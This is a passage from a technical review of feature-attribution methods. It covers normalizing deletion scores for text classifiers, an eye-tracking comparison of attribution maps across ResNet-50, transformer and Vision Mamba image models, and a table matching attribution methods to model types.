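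They also found that the highest score any ranking could reach varied widely. On short restaurant reviews, this limit was around 0.3 for a RoBERTa model (a variant of BERT) trained on film reviews and around 0.8 for a BERT model trained on restaurant reviews. A score of 0.25 would therefore be close to perfect for the first model but poor for the second.

Their remedy is to rescale each score by the limits for the same model and text:

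$$\text{normalized score}=\frac{\text{score}-\text{lowest possible}}{\text{highest possible}-\text{lowest possible}}$$

In the three-word example, the best order of removal gives 1.6 and the worst gives −0.07. The surrogates' ranking therefore gets a normalized score of 1, and a random ranking averages 0.48.

Trying every order is impossible for long texts, since even ten words have 3.6 million orders. Edin and colleagues therefore build the orders one word at a time and keep only the most promising at each step. Keeping $B$ orders per step for a text of $N$ words takes about $BN^2$ runs. With $B=5$, a 100-word text needs 50,000 runs, which took about a minute with BERT on one GPU but would be very expensive through a commercial interface. For news articles, they had to keep 1,000 orders to get stable limits.

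Normalizing deletion scores usually changed the ranking of models much more than the ranking of attribution methods. Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, was used to compare the rankings before and after normalization. Removing the lowest-scored words first from longer restaurant reviews gave a correlation of 0.47 for models and 0.97 for methods. Removing the highest-scored words first from news articles gave 0.25 for models and 0.90 for methods. Raw deletion scores are therefore a fairly safe guide for choosing between methods for one model, but not for comparing models.

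Edin and colleagues tested only transformers, but the problem should be at least as serious when comparing different architectures. SLALOM-eff's deletion score is higher on the TF-IDF network than on the transformers, but this may reflect different limits on the score for each model rather than a better explanation.

Normalizing scores doesn't remove every difference between models. In one study, the best method's normalized score was 0.75 on a BERT model and 0.44 on a RoBERTa model, both trained on film reviews. The study suggests that the RoBERTa model may fit the assumptions of current attribution methods less well. Normalization also doesn't make the altered texts more natural, and the search for the best order may find texts that confuse the model instead of texts that lack the evidence it uses.

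### An eye-tracking study with a different method for each model

Stefani and colleagues compared attribution maps from three kinds of image classifier with recordings of where people looked in chest X-rays and photographs of birds and faces. For ResNet-50, a convolutional network, they used GradCAM, ScoreCAM and AblationCAM, which locate the image regions behind a prediction from the network's last convolutional layer. For a vision transformer they used ViTLRP, the gradient-weighted method of Chefer and colleagues, and for Vision Mamba they used MambaLRP. They used each method with only one architecture, so differences between the maps could come from the model, the method or both.

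The table shows results for the test images. Overlap is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, so identical maps score 1. Correlation measures whether the two maps are strong and weak in the same places.

| Model and method | Birds, overlap | Birds, correlation | X-rays, overlap | X-rays, correlation | Faces, overlap | Faces, correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
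| ResNet-50, GradCAM | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| ResNet-50, ScoreCAM | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Transformer, ViTLRP | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Transformer with frozen layers, ViTLRP | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.65 | −0.04 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Vision Mamba, MambaLRP | 0.34 | 0.13 | 0.82 | −0.01 | 0.36 | −0.11 |

On X-rays, replacing GradCAM with ScoreCAM raised ResNet-50's overlap by 0.19, which is more than the 0.06 gap between ResNet-50 with GradCAM and the transformer. Freezing the transformer's inner layers during training also raised its overlap by 0.17. The Vision Mamba model had frozen inner layers too, and classified only 64% of the X-rays correctly, compared with 81% for the fully trained transformer.

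Stefani and colleagues conclude from Vision Mamba's high overlap on X-rays that its maps cover the right region but have the wrong intensities within it. A nearly uniform map could produce the same numbers. If people's gaze is spread evenly over two thirds of an image, a map that highlights the whole image equally has an overlap of 0.81 with their gaze, even though it contains no information about where they looked. Uniform and random maps would have been useful baselines.

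The researchers also set MambaLRP's negative scores to zero because gaze maps have no equivalent. The other methods already return only positive scores. In their description of MambaLRP, all relevance at the output gate passes through one factor, whereas Rezaei Jafari and colleagues split it equally between the factors. Sending it all through one factor did worse in the original tests on photographs, so this difference could affect the results if the code follows the description.

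Vision Mamba's overlap on X-rays also rose unusually between the training and test images, from 0.74 to 0.82. Stefani and colleagues suspect that MambaLRP's numerical behaviour caused this. If so, the method may also have contributed to the low agreement between Vision Mamba and the other models. Stefani and colleagues take that low agreement as support for the idea that Mamba's attention follows a "fundamentally different visual logic".

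A better comparison would run several methods on all three models. Covering patches of the image and recording the change in output works on any of them. But a shared method can still suit one model better than another, as LIME's weak results on GPT-2 show. It would therefore also help to plant a known visual cue in the training images and check whether each method finds it in each model.

### Matching the method to the model

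The table lists the methods that current evidence favours. Where the third column mentions a missing comparison, the checks above are especially worthwhile.

| What is known and accessible | Methods to try first | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, with weights | AttnLRP or CP-LRP for a fast ranking; SHAP if many runs are affordable; SLALOM-fidel to predict the effect of a few deletions | SLALOM-fidel's lead may come partly from training on light deletions |
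| Mamba, with gradients | MambaLRP to rank tokens; LaTIM to trace information between positions | The main benchmark of MambaLRP did not include LIME or SHAP |
| TF-IDF network | Coefficient times TF-IDF entry if the network is linear; otherwise LIME or SLALOM-eff to rank words | The sizes of SLALOM's scores depend on how the software scales the vector |
| Hybrid model, with weights | Removal of words or sentences, with relevance propagation as a second opinion | Combined rules for attention and state-carrying layers lack deletion tests on hybrid language models |
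| Outputs with probabilities | SHAP or LIME for short texts; ContextCite for long contexts; SLALOM if it predicts held-out texts better | Additive scores can hide redundancy and interactions |
| Answers without probabilities | Removal of whole sentences with repeated calls, or a surrogate fitted to many single answers | Small effects are hard to detect |
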